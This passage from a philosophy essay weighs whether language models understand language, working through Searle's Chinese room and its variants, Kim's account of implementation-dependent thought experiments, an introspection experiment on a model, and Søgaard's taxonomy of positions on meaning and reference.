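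Size also affects the intuition, but unhelpfully. If you enlarged a living brain and walked between its neurons, you would see them releasing chemicals but nothing that looked like understanding. Since brains do understand, failing to see understanding among a system's parts can't be a reliable test of whether the system understands.

Changing who or what does the work in Searle's room can change the evidence for his conclusion. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), which uses the room to teach the method, replaces the man with an unlimited processor and still concludes that handling symbols will never lead to understanding. But a processor can't tell us that it doesn't understand Chinese, as the man could. Searle made a similar change in his answer to the brain simulator reply, where the man opens and closes valves in water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons. As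 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle's evidence is then only our feeling that plumbing doesn't understand, rather than what the man knows.

The same entry describes a case in which Searle takes over the work gradually. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time, and surgeons replace each with an artificial one that Searle operates by radio from his room. Searle follows a program and has no idea what his switches are for. He doesn't know what Otto is talking about, but after the first operation nobody would take that as a reason to say that Otto had stopped understanding English. Eventually Searle runs a large part of Otto's brain, but he is as ignorant as he was at the start. His ignorance therefore can't settle whether Otto understands.

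This doesn't prove that Otto still understands at the end, since small changes can add up to a real difference, as they do when a man goes bald. But anyone who says Otto has stopped understanding needs a reason other than Searle's ignorance.

Whether people wrote the rules or a machine learned them matters in some cases but not in others. Block thought that a machine that learned to converse would have its own intelligence, not just its programmers'. The flashcard sorter, however, knows no more about the replies after months of training than before.

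Access to the world matters most where the system can learn from it. If the octopus visited the islands, it could find out what a coconut is, but a camera wouldn't make Blockhead more intelligent if it only gave the machine more inputs to look up.

Tim Crane applied this change to Searle himself, imagining that Searle had memorised the rules and then gone to live among Chinese people. Crane thought Searle would soon realise what the symbols meant, which would reverse the conclusion that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But Searle would learn this as any newcomer does, by noticing what people were talking about. That supports the view that contact with the world matters, but doesn't show that the memorised program contributed to his understanding.

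### Does the room depend on a 1980s computer?

Kim divides thought experiments by what makes them persuasive. Kim calls cases like the trolley problem structure-dependent, because deciding whether to let one person die to save five would be just as hard if the trolley were a self-driving car. An implementation-dependent case persuades us through a picture of how a system works, so it becomes less persuasive when real systems stop working that way. Kim treats the distinction as a matter of degree and puts the Chinese room near the implementation-dependent end.

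Kim combines two rival accounts of how thought experiments work. The philosopher John Norton holds that they are arguments in disguise, and that the colourful details only make the premises easier to follow. On that view, a conclusion loses its support when a premise stops being true. Tamar Gendler replies that imagining a scene gives us intuitions we couldn't get by going through the premises. This would explain why people still find the Chinese room convincing even though computers have changed greatly since 1980.

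According to Kim, the Chinese room relies on two assumptions about the software. The first is that people write the rules in advance and the symbols are related only by the rulebook, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other word. The second is that nothing in the system registers what kind of question it is handling.

Learned maps of words and Othello-GPT's internal board are evidence against the first assumption. Against the second, Kim cites an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who added the pattern for a concept such as "telescopes" to a model's activity and checked whether the model reported it. The comparison was:

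Chance of reporting the concept after adding its pattern > chance of reporting it after adding a random pattern of similar size

The most capable model passed this test, but even at the best settings it reported the right concept only about 20 per cent of the time. Kim also cites a study of 21 openly available models that found no sign that a model could report on its own word probabilities better than a similar model could report on them. So the second assumption seems false of some models some of the time.

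Kim proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system understands with three separate questions, about the structure it captures, its reports on its own states (self-modelling) and its conscious experience. Kim places the Chinese room high on experience and near zero on the other two, and concludes that it really shows that consciousness alone isn't enough for understanding. Current language models score well on structure and show a little self-modelling, but whether they have experience remains an open question. Kim doesn't claim that they understand.

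I think this description of the room confuses the man, who has the experience, with the rulebook, which Kim says lacks structure. The score for structure also looks too low, because Schank's scripts already represented something about restaurants, and a program that answered as well as a native speaker would presumably represent far more. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* points out that Searle framed his argument so that it didn't depend on the technology of his day.

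Brinz takes the opposite view, that Searle's argument works against learned networks if it works against hand-written rules. His flashcard sorter tests Kim's claim well because it updates the software but keeps a person doing the work. If the intuition came mainly from the 1980s software, it should fade in Brinz's version, but most readers will probably still feel that the sorter understands nothing.

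Kim could reply that the sorter still doesn't know what he is handling, and that we would be less confident of that if he began to report, even unreliably, that he was working on something about emotions. But a language model's reports about itself are part of its output. The sorter could send back boxes that meant "I am thinking about telescopes" without knowing that he had said anything.

Kim is right that a fixed rulebook is a misleading picture of a language model, and it is a mistake to use that picture to argue that a model's internal states bear no relation to the world. Brinz is right that changing the software makes Searle's reasoning no better or worse. The intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese seems to depend mostly on the man inside it.

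### Five positions on meaning, and a sixth

Several of these disputes are about whether a language model's words mean anything. Søgaard sorts the published answers into five positions and argues for a sixth. Each position is a view on whether models have inferential semantics (links between words) and referential semantics (links from words to things). The names in the left-hand column are mine.

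| Position | Inferential? | Referential? | Where reference comes from | Supporters, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | – | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Word relations only | Yes | No | – | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Internal map | Yes | Yes | A match between the model's internal map and the world | Søgaard in earlier work |
| Chains of use | Yes | Yes | The history of the words in the training text | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
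| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after feedback | People's responses during later training | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Map and chains | Yes | Yes | Both the internal map and the history of the words | Søgaard in 2025 |

To choose between neighbouring positions, Søgaard suggests testing whether a model has learned a world model. If it has, it has more than syntax. He requires a world model to cover a good part of our everyday concepts, so Othello-GPT's record of the board is far too limited to count. It does count under the broader definition that most of the Othello researchers use, so two people could agree about every experiment on the network and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

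To show that a model's words also refer, Søgaard looks for a world model that researchers can match to images, brain measurements or some other record of things. The match must help explain the model's success and not be accidental. He calls this weak reference because it links words to another representation, not to the things themselves. The distinction is sensible because a sceptic can grant that matching "cat" to the right group of photographs is an achievement and still ask what makes the photographs about cats.

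Søgaard argues against the "chatbots only" position with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model is already so good at conversation that the later training changes none of its parameters. The original and the chatbot are then identical, yet on this position only the chatbot's words refer to anything. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people put copies of both online, the words of some copies would refer and those of others wouldn't, though nobody could find any difference between the copies.

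It may be less absurd than Søgaard thinks. A forged banknote can match a real one atom for atom and still not be money, because it has the wrong history. People who think a word's reference depends on its history already accept differences of this kind. Søgaard's sixth position also gives history a role, so he may have to accept some of them himself.

He has a stronger objection to relying on history alone. Two models read the sentence "Benny slams the door" and learn to predict "door". One connects "door" with slamming, the other with Benny. They learned from the same text, so the word has the same history in both, but it seems clear that the first has understood more. The difference must be inside the models. So history can't be the whole of understanding, though it might still be enough for reference.

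Søgaard therefore allows that words can get their meaning from different sources. A model may get the meanings of colour words from its internal map and those of proper names from chains of use. This fits the examples well, because colours form an orderly pattern that a learner can pick up from text, while nothing about Giuseppe Peano would let anyone work out his name.

### What critics mean by "real" understanding

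Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that critics who say language models don't "really" understand often rely on the Chinese room but seldom explain what real understanding is. Presumably the room would really understand if the man answered from his own knowledge of Chinese instead of following the rules, but the people outside would get the same answers either way. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore think the critics are making a claim about something that nobody can observe from outside, in machines or in other people.

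The complaint is fairer as a criticism of people who borrow Searle's story than of Searle himself. He said what was missing, at first naming reference and later consciousness. He also agreed that it would be reasonable to credit a robot with understanding if it behaved exactly like a person, but he thought you should change your mind once you found out that a computer was running it.

Van Dijk and colleagues prefer to ask when it is useful to say that a system understands. Following Dennett's intentional stance, they argue that it can help to talk about what a chatbot knows or has mixed up, whether or not it has mental states in any deeper sense.

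Blockhead is a difficulty for this view because treating the machine as an intelligent person would predict its replies very well. The description would therefore be useful, even though the machine only looks things up. Van Dijk and colleagues could answer that scientists want more from a description than everyday users do. For instance, they say it should also fit with other accepted theories, and calling a lookup table intelligent would fit badly with what we know about intelligence. But then they would be accepting Block's point that it matters how the machine works.

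Millière and Buckner agree that people use words such as "understanding" in different ways, and add that these differences affect what people count as evidence. Someone who thinks reference depends on a word's history will look at where the training text came from. Someone who thinks meaning lies in the relations among concepts will examine the network's internal states. A problem for the first view is the doubt about whether models have intentions. A problem for the second is that if a word's meaning depends on its relations to every other concept, changing one belief might change the meaning of all your words.

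Millière and Buckner also distinguish what we can know about a model before training, such as its data and task, from what we can learn by studying the finished model. The octopus and Thai library arguments use the first kind of evidence, and the tests on Clever Hans and Othello-GPT use the second. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that because developers trained a model to predict the next token, it does nothing else. The same reasoning would imply that animals do nothing but reproduce, since evolution selected them for reproducing.

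Bender and Koller don't quite make this mistake, because their argument depends on what information the text contains as well as on the training task.
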